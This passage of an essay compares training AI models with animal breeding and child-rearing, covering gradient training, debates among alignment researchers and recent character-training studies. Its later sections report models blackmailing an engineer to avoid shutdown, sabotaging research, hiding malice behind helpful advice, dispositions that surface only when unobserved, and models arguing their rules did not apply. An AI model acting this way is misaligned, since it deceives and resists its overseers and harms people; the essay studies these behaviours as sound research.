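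Occasional checks can easily miss a lie. Suppose the daughter says every Saturday that she is at a friend's house, and on one Saturday in ten she isn't. If her mother phones the friend's parents on five Saturdays picked at random, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that all five calls will confirm the story. She would need 29 calls to have a 95% chance of catching at least one lie. If the daughter can guess which Saturdays her mother will phone, even 29 calls that confirm the story are weak evidence that she is telling the truth on the other Saturdays.

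The calls may still be worth making for their effect on the daughter, who can't know in advance which Saturdays her mother will check. They may also lead her to share fewer of the confidences that had made checking seem unnecessary. The published studies don't settle which effect is larger, and it probably depends on the girl. A parent can more safely avoid making a child suffer for confessing. If the reasoning about C and L carries over from small children to teenagers, a father who reacts furiously to what his son admits is cutting off his best source of information.

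### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

Parents also judge their methods by results, but they can't know whether a kind and grateful grown son would have turned out differently if they had raised him another way. The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which the Harvard physician Richard Clarke Cabot began in Massachusetts in the 1930s, is a rare case in which researchers can compare people's impressions of their upbringing with a proper control group.

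*Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) describes a crime prevention programme for boys aged 5 to 13 from working-class districts. Schools, churches and the police referred some because they stole, played truant or had tantrums, and the organisers added a similar number of ordinary boys so that taking part would not mark anyone as a delinquent. Psychologists rated 650 boys on 142 variables, including health, aggressiveness and home life, and sorted them into 325 matched pairs. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair got the programme.

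Cabot called the treatment "directed friendship". Paid counsellors visited each boy about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They took the boys on trips, tutored them, sent them to summer camps, encouraged them to go to church and advised their families. The control boys got no special help. Wartime shortages, including petrol rationing, cut the study to 253 pairs in 1942 and ended the programme in 1945.

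Assessments in 1948 and 1956 found no effect on crime. In the late 1970s the criminologist Joan McCord traced the men, then about 47. Most of the treated men who answered her questions remembered the programme as helpful. Yet compared with the control group, the treated men were more likely to have committed at least two crimes, to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness, to have high blood pressure or heart trouble, and to have died before 35. They also had less prestigious jobs.

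The men need not have been lying or confused. A man who remembers a counsellor taking him camping and teaching him to read may be perfectly right that the counsellor was good to him. He has no way to observe the life he would have had without the programme, and his pair in the control group gives an estimate of it. McCord did not have to decide whether anyone was sincere, or discover what the counsellors had done wrong, in order to compare convictions and deaths. (One later suspicion is that the summer camps brought troubled boys together and let them learn from each other.)

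The finding of harm is less secure than its fame suggests. Even after careful matching, random assignment leaves some differences to chance. Fathers were absent from 31% of the treated boys' homes and 23% of the control boys' homes, which may have put the treated boys at a disadvantage from the start, although fewer of their fathers were unemployed (8% against 19%). McCord's outcomes also overlap, since heavy drinking can lead to crime, illness and an early death, so they are not fully independent evidence of harm. Welsh and colleagues followed the men until 2017, when at least 88% of them had died, and found no significant difference in mortality. Eighteen treated men and 14 control men had died before the age of 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Welsh and colleagues did not re-examine crime, drinking or mental illness.

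Even on a cautious reading, two decades of records and McCord's later follow-up do not support the men's belief that the programme had helped them. Reaching that conclusion required a control group, several hundred boys and about thirty years, and it applies to the treated boys as a group. McCord could not tell which of them the programme had harmed, and it may have helped some of those who thanked their counsellors.

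## How gradient training differs from breeding and from upbringing

McCord could judge the effects of a kind upbringing only because Cabot's study had a control group. A developer can get a control by saving a copy of a model before a round of training. The developer can then put the same questions to the trained model and the saved copy, and any consistent difference in the answers comes from the training. Parents and breeders can't make this comparison because they have no untreated copy of the same child or fox.

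Training a neural network differs from breeding and upbringing in other ways too. Some make a disposition easier to instil, some make it easier to confirm, and a few help with one but hinder the other.

### What one update can change

A training program changes a network by the rule

Δθ = −η∇L

Here θ is the list of the network's parameters, L is the error, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the step size, which was 0.05 in the earlier one-parameter example. Lande's equation for breeding, Δz = Gβ, has a similar form, in which a list of changes equals a list of pressures times a multiplier. In breeding, the multiplier is G, the population's existing genetic variation, so a trait with no genetic variation will not change however strongly the breeder selects on it. In gradient training, the multiplier is the step size, which the developer sets, though most large models use a refinement in which the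 program adjusts it for each parameter separately. Gradient training needs no variation among individuals, because the program calculates how a small change in each parameter of a single network would affect the error.

The breeder also learns much less from each choice. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Learning that a fox is in the tamest tenth of its generation gives about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10). By this measure, a breeder who chose 200 such parents in each of 50 generations would add at most 33,000 bits, or about four kilobytes, to the line, and luck in rearing and testing would waste much of that. The breeder never learns which of a fox's genes made it friendly, so its cubs inherit half of its other genes too.

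A gradient contains a separate number for every parameter, and a large network has billions of them. But the program computes the gradient from a passage of text, so the update cannot contain more information than the passage did. English carries roughly one bit per letter, so a page might hold 3,000 bits. That is still about a thousand times what a breeder learns from choosing one parent, and the gradient directs it to the parameters that affect the error. The advantage shrinks later in training, when a rater says only which of two answers is better, because that choice provides at most one bit. In this respect, the stage that teaches a model how to behave is closer to breeding than the stage that teaches it English is.

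Cold Takes' *Supplement to Why AI alignment could be hard* describes a simpler search that resembles breeding more closely than gradient training does. A program starts with a random strategy for noughts and crosses, changes a handful of moves at random, and keeps the new strategy if it beats the old one. Testing the parameters of a large network one at a time would take billions of trials. Gradient training calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the result, for all the parameters at once, with about as much computation as running the network a few times.

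This is one reason *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that gradient training will remove unwanted behaviour more efficiently than breeding does. The post overstates the contrast a little. It describes breeders as waiting generations for a useful mutation, or at least a new kind of animal, whereas the fox breeders probably made most of their progress by concentrating differences that the founding foxes already carried. But a developer does have a more powerful tool than a breeder for instilling whatever the error or reward measures.

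Gradient training's ability to fit a measure closely is a drawback when the measure is slightly wrong. Breeding exploits a flaw in a score slowly, so Guiding Eyes had time to notice that its dogs were becoming oversensitive. Gradient training can exploit a flaw within a single run. It also makes it harder to confirm that a network has the intended disposition, because a network that fits its training measure this closely will do well on any similar test.

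### Side effects that a developer can compute

Correlated responses occur in gradient training as well. Let a and b be two training examples with errors L_a and L_b. If the program takes one small step to improve a, it changes the parameters by −η∇L_a, and the error on b changes by approximately

change in L_b ≈ −η ∇L_a · ∇L_b

The dot means that we multiply the two gradients entry by entry and add the results. Suppose the network has two parameters, η is 0.1, the gradient for a is (3, 1) and the gradient for b is (2, −1). A training step on a is (−0.3, −0.1). The error on a changes by 3 × (−0.3) + 1 × (−0.1) = −1. The error on b changes by 2 × (−0.3) + (−1) × (−0.1) = −0.5, so the network has improved at b without training on b.

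If the gradient for b were (−2, 1), the same step would raise the error on b by 0.5. For instance, a might be a conversation in which raters reward the model for agreeing with a user about a film, and b might be one in which a user with chest pains says he doesn't need a doctor. A developer who looked only at the film conversations would see steady improvement.

The remedy is also like a breeder's. Training on both examples together adds their gradients, which gives (3, 1) + (−2, 1) = (1, 2) and a step of (−0.1, −0.2). The error on a falls by 0.5 instead of 1, and the error on b stays the same. Protecting b therefore halves the progress on a, and the developer must have thought to include b.

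The dot products between pairs of examples play the same role as G does for pairs of traits. Like G, they are symmetric, so a step on a changes the error on b as much as a step on b would change the error on a. A breeder has to estimate G from the records of many relatives, but a developer can calculate any dot product exactly. This makes side effects easier to predict, which helps with confirming, but the formula holds only for one small step, and training takes many, with the gradients changing along the way. Developers also can't calculate a dot product for a situation they haven't imagined. The selective-breeding post concedes that narrow training sometimes swings a model's apparent personality and values in ways that recent rewards seldom change a person's.

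### What the learner starts with

Belyaev's foxes were already social mammals when he began breeding them, whereas a network starts with random parameters and no social instincts. But before anyone trains it to be helpful or honest, it has learned to predict an enormous amount of human writing. People who study AI disagree sharply about whether that is an adequate substitute for social instincts.

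Writers also disagree about which parts of AI development correspond to evolution and which to parenting. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a 2026 review of De Kai's book *Raising AI*, suggests that the scientists who design learning algorithms act more like evolution than like parents, because they determine what kinds of minds are possible. On this view, the engineers who train a model are its early parents. While questioning Yudkowsky online, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander said instead that evolution and childhood shape a person at different times and by different methods, whereas in AI one algorithm does both jobs at once.

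Yudkowsky had already criticized the idea of raising an AI like a child in *Detached Lever Fallacy*, an essay that imagines programmers writing an AI's code line by line. The title comes from a science-fiction plot in which a captain takes a lever from a captured alien ship that can pass through solid objects, and his own ship can then do the same. The plot makes no sense, because the lever worked only when it was connected to the alien machinery. Yudkowsky thinks kindly but occasionally strict parenting likewise works only because of machinery that evolution built into human children, so an AI that wanted only paperclips would still want only those after a loving childhood.

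Yudkowsky compares a child's response to good parents to an animal growing a thick coat in cold weather. Such an animal needs more genetic machinery than one whose coat is always thick, because it must also sense the cold and respond to it. But an observer who sees the coat thicken when the weather changes may mistakenly give the weather all the credit. If Yudkowsky is right, a conditional response like the child's is harder to build than unconditional niceness, so it would be odd for a developer to start by copying the upbringing. The hand-raised wolves were brought up much like puppies and the Kelloggs' chimpanzee much like a child, and they responded only in part, which supports his view.

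The later conversation, *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, applied the argument to gradient training. Alexander asked why most punished children learn "don't steal" instead of "don't get caught stealing", and whether an AI might learn the same. Yudkowsky answered that children are born with a set of parts from which a conscience can grow. Alexander offered another explanation. A five-year-old steals so badly that he gets caught even when he expects not to, so both rules fit his experience. He settles on never stealing and doesn't revisit the question when he is old enough to get away with it.

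Yudkowsky rejected Alexander's explanation, partly because the Soviet Union had failed to raise a new kind of selfless citizen, and partly because people solve a certain logic puzzle more easily when it involves catching cheats. Neither is strong evidence about stealing, since Soviet schooling was not a controlled experiment and people can be good at spotting cheats without being reluctant to cheat. But even if Alexander's explanation were true, it would not reassure developers much, because it depends on the child being a poor judge of when adults will catch him, and a capable model may judge well when it will be caught.

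Yudkowsky's deeper reason is that the genome is small. He estimates that the human genome holds 750 megabytes, that 90% of it does nothing useful, and that a tenth of the rest specifies the wiring of the brain. That leaves 7.5 megabytes to lay out roughly 100 trillion connections. Instincts therefore have to be compact, and evolution builds them from whatever is already there. For example, people predict one another partly by imagining themselves in the other person's place. Feeling some of what they imagine takes little extra wiring, and it helps them make friends and earn favours. A large network trained by gradient descent has no such pressure to be compact, so Yudkowsky does not expect it to reach the same solution.

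Networks may be under a different pressure towards simplicity. Some theory and evidence suggest that gradient training tends to find simple rules that fit the data, because more parameter settings produce simple rules than complex ones. If so, a network is less likely to fill up with arbitrary special cases. But the simplest rule may not be a kind one, since "say what the rater likes" is also simple.

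Alex Turner, an AI researcher who, with Quintin Pope, has argued that human development holds useful evidence about alignment, objects to the appeal to evolution. If a trait required the selection pressure that first produced it, he says, aeroplanes could not fly. This fairly answers anyone who says only evolution could produce kindness. Yudkowsky's claim is narrower. He accepts that machines could in principle have whatever mechanisms people have, but denies that an ordinary upbringing would put them there.

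Pope gives a more specific reply, according to a summary of his *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. Evolution could not make our ancestors care about genetic fitness directly because they had no concept of it, whereas human values appear throughout a modern AI system's training data. The selective-breeding post extends this to dogs, whose genes contain no concept of what people want from a companion. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith makes a similar point. A language model has to understand ideas like honesty and helpfulness early in its training, which makes them more likely to shape its motives. He thinks the motives might still turn out strange, and the selective-breeding post also notes that a model can understand a value without acting on it.

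Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's innate drives and their relevance to AI safety, comes closer to Yudkowsky on children. His *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* responds to an essay by Pope and Nora Belrose that puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Pope and Belrose wrote that parents have only crude tools for shaping children into kind adults, and that these tools work strikingly well. Byrnes replies that this is almost like crediting parents with their children's four-chambered hearts. He thinks most of the credit belongs to evolved drives, which might take only hundreds of lines of code to describe if anyone knew what they were. His claim goes further than the evidence on families supports, since the Bucharest trial and the mentoring trial both found that care can change conduct, although the children in those trials already had the evolved drives.

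Language is one test of how far the lever argument reaches. The chimpanzee Gua lived in a talking household and never spoke. Children who hear only a jumble of makeshift languages grow up speaking a properly grammatical one, and Yudkowsky cites this to show how much children bring to learning language. Language models lack this inborn ability, yet they write fluent English. Gradient training built other machinery that produces language, though it needed far more words than any child hears. It might also build machinery for kindness, in which case human text would make a good disposition easier to instil than the lever argument suggests.

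Gradient training would not make the disposition easier to confirm. Anyone can check whether a model writes good English by reading its output, but considerate English can come from a system that would act very differently if it had the chance. Byrnes notes that people imitate others because they want to, while a network that has had only its initial training produces the text it expects to come next. A boy who copies his father's good manners therefore reveals much more about his disposition than a network does by politely continuing a polite conversation.

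### Squiggles

Even a network that has learned the right concepts may have learned them imperfectly. In an exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky predicted that gradient training would produce systems that mostly do what their trainers want but have "weird squiggles" in their behaviour. He based this on image classifiers, which can mistake an animal for a bus when the photograph has been altered too slightly for a person to notice. The altered photograph looks typical of the training photographs, so ordinary tests are unlikely to include anything that reveals the flaw. Yudkowsky does not think more computing power will remove the squiggles.

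Carlsmith accepts that AI systems may have flaws like this but doubts that they must be disastrous. Image classifiers make odd mistakes but are still useful, because they only have to be right about enough of the pictures they actually receive. He thinks an AI that follows instructions safely could be similar. It would need to refuse every opportunity to seize power that arose, but its reasons need not be human ones, and it could make harmless mistakes elsewhere. An AI that pursued its own idea of a good world as hard as it could would have much less room for error.

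How much room there is depends on how the system comes across its inputs. Suppose a model misjudges one plan in a million, rating a terrible plan as excellent. If a tester tries 100,000 plans at random, the chance of finding a misjudged one is about 10%. But if the model searches through ten million plans for the one it rates highest, it will come across about ten misjudged plans and probably choose one of them. A fox does not search through millions of possible responses to a gloved hand, so breeders never had to worry much about this. The squiggles objection is therefore stronger against systems that search widely for ways to reach a goal than against those that answer one question at a time.

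The two men also disagreed about how much trouble to expect. Yudkowsky pointed to generative adversarial networks, a method in which one network makes images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. He said that if Christiano's hopes were realistic, the method would have worked more or less the first time anyone tried it. Christiano replied that it had. According to its inventor, Ian Goodfellow, the first version worked the night he thought of it. Later versions were unstable, but Christiano thought in predictable ways. The anecdote is evidence against Yudkowsky's general pessimism about new methods, but we can learn little from it about squiggles, because a network can make convincing pictures and still have flaws that nobody has looked for.

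### Choosing what to reward

Parents cannot choose what a child enjoys. They can praise him or take away his pudding, but they cannot stop him enjoying the power he feels when he frightens his sister. The selective-breeding post regards this as a serious handicap, because the human brain often rewards cruelty, cheating and lying. By contrast, a breeder can select for any heritable behaviour, and a developer can reward any behaviour. The post suggests that developers could produce a better-than-human character by rewarding behaviour better than people's own.

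Pope and Belrose summarise the advantage by saying that for an AI, "we are the innate reward system". Pope uses this to answer one of Yudkowsky's favourite examples, the human taste for ice cream, which evolution didn't select for. Our ancestors had no ice cream, so natural selection couldn't act against wanting it. But developers can penalise a model whenever they see it do something they don't want.

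One sceptic sarcastically summed up this kind of proposal as using the true reward function so that the AI won't be misaligned. The criticism is fair if "true" means free of mistakes. Guiding Eyes had complete control over which dogs it bred, but selecting for success in its own programme still produced some oversensitive dogs. In a comparable AI example from the selective-breeding post, developers want users to enjoy talking to a model, so training can reward the model for agreeing with a troubled user's delusions.

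Raters can also reward only what they recognise. If a model gives a false answer and the rater believes it, the training program makes similar answers more likely. Adults in the pooled experiments disbelieved fewer than half of children's lies. Someone rating an answer about contract law or computer code may be no better at spotting a confident error, and would then teach the model which errors raters miss. The punitive school seems to have taught its pupils to lie well in much the same way.

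Byrnes adds that ratings are not a substitute for innate drives. The drive behind laughter may be an odd arrangement of hormones and signals deep in the brain, from which an adult's sense of humour develops over many years. Raters reward jokes that suit the adult sense of humour, so training on ratings aims directly at that and skips the years of development. This may be quicker, but nobody knows whether the skipped stages help a person's values hold in new situations.

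Controlling the reward makes it easier for a trainer to instil a disposition they can recognise in the model's behaviour. It does little to help them confirm that the model has the disposition, because a measure used to guide training is not an independent check.

### Looking inside and making changes

Belrose and Pope describe AI systems as "white boxes" and human brains as "black boxes". They argue that if parents could observe and alter everything in a child's brain, an algorithm could calculate which changes to the brain's connections would produce the behaviour the parents wanted. Parents can't do this, so they rely on rewards, punishments and good examples, and a rebellious child may do the opposite of what they intended. Developers can make this calculation for a neural network, so training an AI should be easier than bringing up a child.

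Nate Soares objected in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that having a network's parameters is very different from understanding what the network is doing. Pope replied that this missed the point, because an optimiser with access to every parameter controls a system better than rewards applied from outside, even if the person using it has no idea how the system works.

Pope and Soares are both largely right, because they are discussing different tasks. Pope's reply is about instilling a disposition, and direct access to the parameters does help with that, for the same reason that gradients are more efficient than selection. Soares's objection is about confirming that the disposition is there, or at least confirming it in a way that requires explaining the mechanism. The people who run the training program can explain very little of how the network works, even though the program has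 full access to its parameters.

Byrnes would like everyone to stop using both terms and agree on two facts. The first is that anyone with the network can read or change all of its parameters, which is impossible even for a mouse brain. The second is that if a model reliably answers "apple" to some question, a satisfying explanation of why it didn't say "banana" might take decades of work. By contrast, the designers of an aeroplane that always tilts left in thin air could probably explain the tilt fairly soon.

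Alexander and Yudkowsky discussed the same gap. Yudkowsky thought that scientists then understood people better than they understood GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, even though every part of GPT-2 was open to inspection. He attributed this to neuroscience's greater funding, which had been billions of dollars a year. The comparison is several years old, and Carlsmith notes that researchers now often find recognisable human concepts inside language models, though he adds that they are more likely to notice and report the concepts they recognise.

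Soares expects research into how networks work to show people how to build more powerful systems before it shows them how to make those systems safe. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* makes the same prediction, and adds that the fastest route to stronger systems probably teaches people little about how they work. If so, by the time people have better tools for reading networks, they could also have systems that require even better tools.

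Repeated experiments may help confirm a disposition sooner than explanations do. A developer can put a model in a simulated situation, record what it does, erase its memory of the episode, and try again with one detail changed. Psychologists cannot do that with a child, who remembers the last experiment and may tell other children about it. Byrnes warns that the method would work less well on an AI that keeps learning as a person does, because reading the morning's newspaper would change it and put the earlier results in doubt. Belrose answered that developers could let the system learn for a while in various settings as part of the experiment and watch what happens. Soares worries that a capable system will notice signs that a situation is simulated and that its choices have no real consequences.

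Belrose and Pope also argue that gradient training would remove a secret plan to kill people, because it could turn the circuits that hold the plan into circuits that improve performance. Byrnes replies that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it. Training would leave something harmful in place if it never affected the output during training. Suppose a network predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is zero in every training example. The gradient for w₂ is proportional to x₂, so it is always zero and w₂ keeps its initial value. If x₂ is nonzero only when nobody can stop the network, w₂ will first affect the output in that situation.

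The parameters of real networks usually do several jobs at once, and many training programs shrink unused parameters towards zero, so Belrose and Pope's argument has some force. But the example assumes only that the relevant situation was missing from training. Breeders face the same limitation, since a gene that affects a dog's behaviour only in a burning house has no effect on the dog's score in a kennel.

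### A learner that outgrows its trainers

No breeder has produced an animal that could outwit the breeder. Selection made the foxes friendlier, but they remained caged and under human control. Animal breeding therefore provides almost no evidence about whether docility lasts when the docile party becomes the more capable one. Children do become more capable than their parents, but only modestly, and they enter a world of other adults about as clever as they are.

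Yudkowsky thinks the difference is decisive, and he reluctantly uses a religious upbringing to explain why. Suppose parents train their son to defer to scripture, and an inspection of his thoughts at twenty shows that his faith is real. If someone then kept increasing the son's intelligence, Yudkowsky expects that the son's way of forming beliefs would eventually break down. The inspection was accurate, but only for the mind he had at twenty. Similarly, an AI might sincerely defer to people at one level of ability and stop when it can examine and rewrite its own thinking.

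Yudkowsky also compares deference to the belief that 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17). A very intelligent mind could believe this, but almost everything it learned about arithmetic would count against the belief. He thinks deference is similarly hard to maintain in a system that pursues goals well, because most ways of pursuing them better involve deferring less.

Soares describes how the change could happen even if training reproduced its target exactly. Suppose developers trained an AI to think exactly as the mathematician John von Neumann did. It might reason, as von Neumann would in its place, that it was not human, that strange beings were trying to use it, and that it should work out what it wanted before helping them. The training would have succeeded, but the same habits of thought would lead to different conclusions because the AI's situation differed from von Neumann's.

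Greater ability also brings more options, as it did when people invented contraception. Soares says that squirrels bred to reproduce will not invent birth control, but that this is no evidence of what cleverer squirrels would do. Carlsmith, on the other hand, complains that pessimists count every alarming incident as evidence that alignment is hard but never count good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easy.

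A calculation shows that both views are partly right. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and a present-day model would behave well in some new situation 99% of the time if it were easy and 90% of the time if it were hard. One good result raises the probability that alignment is easy from 50% to only about 52%, while one bad result lowers it to about 9%. So it can be reasonable to learn more from failures. But successes still count, and ten independent ones would raise the probability to about 72%. Soares would say that today's models would behave well 99% of the time in either case. If so, even a thousand good results would leave the probability at 50%, but bad results would not change it either.

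The optimists mostly hope to avoid a sudden jump in ability. Belrose and Pope expect each generation of controllable AI to help control the next, and Carlsmith wants to use systems of intermediate ability for research on making later ones safe. Both depend on the helping systems being trustworthy. A developer might get useful work from an untrustworthy system by watching it closely, but could not safely let it judge its successor.

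Pope also disputes the best-known precedent for a sudden jump in abilities, which is the rapid growth of human abilities after millions of years of slow evolution. According to *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he attributes that growth to culture, which let each generation keep part of what earlier ones had learned. He therefore sees no reason to infer a similar jump in AI. If he is right, developers may get more chances to correct mistakes, though gradual progress could still lead to abilities that nobody can test safely.

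Christiano compares alignment to writing an encryption program. The programmers need many attempts to make it work, but afterwards they can raise its security setting as computers get faster without solving the problem again. He put the chance that alignment is like this at more than a third, and took Yudkowsky to be more than 90% confident that it is not. Christiano's figure is not reassuring if there is only one attempt, and he did not claim it was. He also wanted to prepare for the possibility that every increase in ability requires new work.

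A growing gap in ability between a system and its overseers clearly makes its disposition harder to confirm, because testers cannot safely create the situations that matter most, those in which the system could defeat its overseers. Carlsmith, who is among the more hopeful, agrees that motives have to generalise correctly the first time safety depends on it. The effect on instilling a disposition is much less certain, because nobody has yet observed whether a trained disposition survives when the system becomes much more intelligent than the people who trained it.

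### Copies that fail together

A developer who trains an excellent model can run as many copies as the computers allow. Every copy has exactly the same parameters and so keeps the whole gain, which makes a disposition much easier to spread once the developer has instilled it. A breeder can breed from an excellent dog, but its puppies will be worse on average, and parents have to start again with each child.

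Copying also makes some tests much faster. Confirming a low rate of serious bites meant following about 600 dogs for their whole lives, but a developer can run 600 trials of a model in an afternoon, and the results apply to every copy. However, those trials include only the situations somebody put into them, while 600 dogs in 600 homes would also meet fireworks, toddlers, burglars and many other things that no tester had thought of.

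The disadvantage appears when something does go wrong. Dogs have different genes and different upbringings, so their failures are largely separate, although a popular sire can spread a fault through a breed. Copies of a model share all their faults. Suppose there are n dogs or copies, each with a probability p of failing in some new situation, and the correlation between any two failures is ρ. The average number of failures is np whatever ρ is, but the variance is

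np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With n = 1,000 and p = 0.5%, the results are:

| Correlation between failures | Average number of failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 22.4 |
| 1 | 5 | 70.5 |

If the dogs fail independently, there is less than one chance in 10,000 that more than 15 of the thousand will fail. If a thousand copies of a model fail with a correlation of 1, there is a 99.5% chance that none fails and a 0.5% chance that all do. The correlation for real copies is somewhere in between, because they work on different tasks and most language models choose their words partly at random. But even a correlation of 0.01 more than triples the standard deviation of the number of failures.

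When failures happen at different times, people have time to respond. A kennel can change its pairings, and a developer can release a model to a few users first. A limited release can reveal faults that show up at a steady rate, but not a fault that appears only when some condition becomes true everywhere at once, such as a change in the news or a widely shared piece of text that misleads the model. The first users would see nothing unusual, and then everybody would see the failure on the same day. The developer can at least correct every copy it controls with one update, which no breeder can do for dogs already in people's homes.

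Correlated failure also weakens a common reason for optimism about groups of AI systems. Belrose has argued that decent people have kept dangerous ones more or less under control for millennia, so good AI systems should be able to do the same with bad ones. Critics pointed to the slave trade and the destruction of Native American peoples as cases where this failed. Where it did work, that was partly because people do not all turn bad at once. If the police and the burglars were copies of one person, whatever made the burglars steal would probably make the police steal too. A developer could use different models to watch one another, but models trained on much the same text by much the same methods may still share more faults than two unrelated dogs do.

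## Dispositions trained into language models, and what tests of them show

Since 2025, researchers have trained chosen characters into language models and then tried to dislodge them. Their results let us check the claim about instilling and confirming dispositions on models themselves, without relying on foxes or children. Much of the evidence comes from companies reporting on their own products, especially Anthropic, which develops Claude, so open studies that outsiders can repeat are particularly useful.

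### How character training works

Character training starts with a written description of the character. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude, and states that the document plays a crucial role in training. Anthropic has not published every detail of how it uses such documents. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released their own complete method in *Open Character Training*, and used it to give three small models eleven personas, from poetic to malicious.

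They wrote about ten first-person statements for each persona. A larger model then read the statements and answered a set of prompts in character, while the small model answered the same prompts without seeing them. This gave every prompt a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training on such pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation, mainly reduces

loss = −ln σ(β(Δ₁ − Δ₂))

Here Δ₁ is how much the natural logarithm of the preferred answer's probability has risen since training began, and Δ₂ is the same quantity for the rejected answer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and Maiya's group set β to 0.1. At the start both Δs are 0, so the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If Δ₁ rises to 5 and Δ₂ falls to −5, the loss drops to −ln σ(1), or 0.31. For a 100-word answer, a Δ₁ of 5 requires each word to become only about 5% more probable on average.

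In the last step, the researchers trained the small model on 10,000 reflections it had written about its own character and 2,000 conversations it had held with a copy of itself, to fill in details that the written statements had left out.

To test whether the personas would last, Maiya's group told the models to drop any role-play and used a classifier to predict the persona from each answer. Character training held up better on average than instructing the model to adopt the persona. In another test, the original model answered a question in its ordinary manner and the trained model had to continue. The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it identifies every persona correctly, was between 0.86 and 0.95 for the three models, and between 0.66 and 0.84 when they were trained without the self-written material.

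These results are good evidence about the assistants' manner. The classifier could tell a sarcastic refusal from a gentle one, but it did not test whether a "loving" assistant would treat someone well if it controlled their bank account. The same method also produced an assistant that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice, so gradient training can evidently instil a bad character by the same steps as a good one.

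The three models also became more alike. Maiya's group had each model choose repeatedly between pairs of traits, then ranked about 150 traits by how often the model chose them. The rankings of different models correlated at 0.44 on average before training and at 0.87 after training on the loving persona. The models had all learned from human writing before the character training, which may have helped them converge.

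### Teaching reasons as well as actions

In fictional scenarios that Anthropic devised, models acting as a company's email agent sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this behaviour from Claude Sonnet 4. They tested the model in scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time, averaged across the three.

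They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted it. The rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new examples in which the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%, although the assistant had acted correctly in both sets. In a third set, the assistant faced no temptation and instead gave careful advice to a user who described a dilemma of their own. Training on 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this set worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the temptation examples, and brought the rate to about 1%.

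Another drawback of the temptation examples was that they lowered misconduct on the test but not in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on such examples, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A low blackmail rate was therefore much better evidence of good behaviour elsewhere for Opus 4.5 than for Sonnet 4.5, and an outsider who saw only the rates could not have known this. In July 2026, after progress on the original blackmail scenarios, Anthropic described new simulated settings in which AI agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript.

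Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, showed that good examples may reveal little about the disposition they instil. They trained two copies of a model on documents explaining a taste for certain cheeses. The first copy's documents attributed the taste to a preference for affordable things, and the second's to a preference for American things. Both copies then learned from the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards the first tended to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture.

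The same technique reduced misconduct in the email scenarios. Li's group trained two models on documents explaining why an AI should accept its own replacement, then on ordinary conversations that followed those principles. The misconduct rate fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Without the documents, training on conversations with written-out reasoning lowered the rates to 48% and 14%. With far more of these conversations, the second model's rate fell close to zero, so the documents may mainly reduce the amount of training data needed.

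### Getting the amount right

Nobody has a unit for kindness, which makes it hard to say whether a model has enough of it. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, chose a disposition that they could specify exactly. They wanted AI agents to be averse to risking money and other resources, because even an agent with bad goals might then accept a modest payment to cooperate instead of gambling on a rebellion. Their target was the utility function

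u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

where x is an amount in dollars. A coin toss for $100 has an average utility of −(0.5 × e⁻¹ + 0.5 × 1), or −0.684, which is also the utility of a certain $38. An agent with the right degree of caution should therefore take a certain $39 over the coin toss, but prefer the coin toss to a certain $37.

Dhoot's group put this attitude into a written character and trained four models on it. After training, the two Gemma models behaved much as they did when given the description. The two Qwen models could follow the description just as well when they had it, but improved much less from training. Even so, when the researchers changed the form of the questions, the best character-trained Qwen versions chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on worked answers. On Gemma, worked answers did at least as well as character training. Training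 on the same written character can therefore work much better in some models than in others, and nobody would know in advance in which ones.

The larger Gemma model also overshot and was too cautious on every gamble near the threshold. A test using only easy choices would not have shown this. In what breeders would call a correlated response, all four models became more inclined toward immediate rewards, though nobody had trained them to be.

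### Rewards that oppose the character

Kutasov's group found that their improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards. But those rewards favoured harmless behaviour, as the earlier training had. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tried rewards that worked against such behaviour.

Researchers trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-20b to have a character with five rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm and one against cheating in evaluations. They then rewarded these versions and the original model for answering harmful requests written in a particular format. After 60 training steps, the original model gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of such requests, up from 8%. The character-trained models did so for 60%, and after 120 steps their rate was nearly as high as the original model's.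 When the researchers also rewarded the character-trained models for following their rules on some of the other prompts, the rate still reached 65%.

Even the delay had little to do with the rule against harm, since a model whose character lacked that rule held out about as well. The character did affect how the models reasoned. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued that their rules did not apply, for example because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did so before only 34% of its harmful answers.

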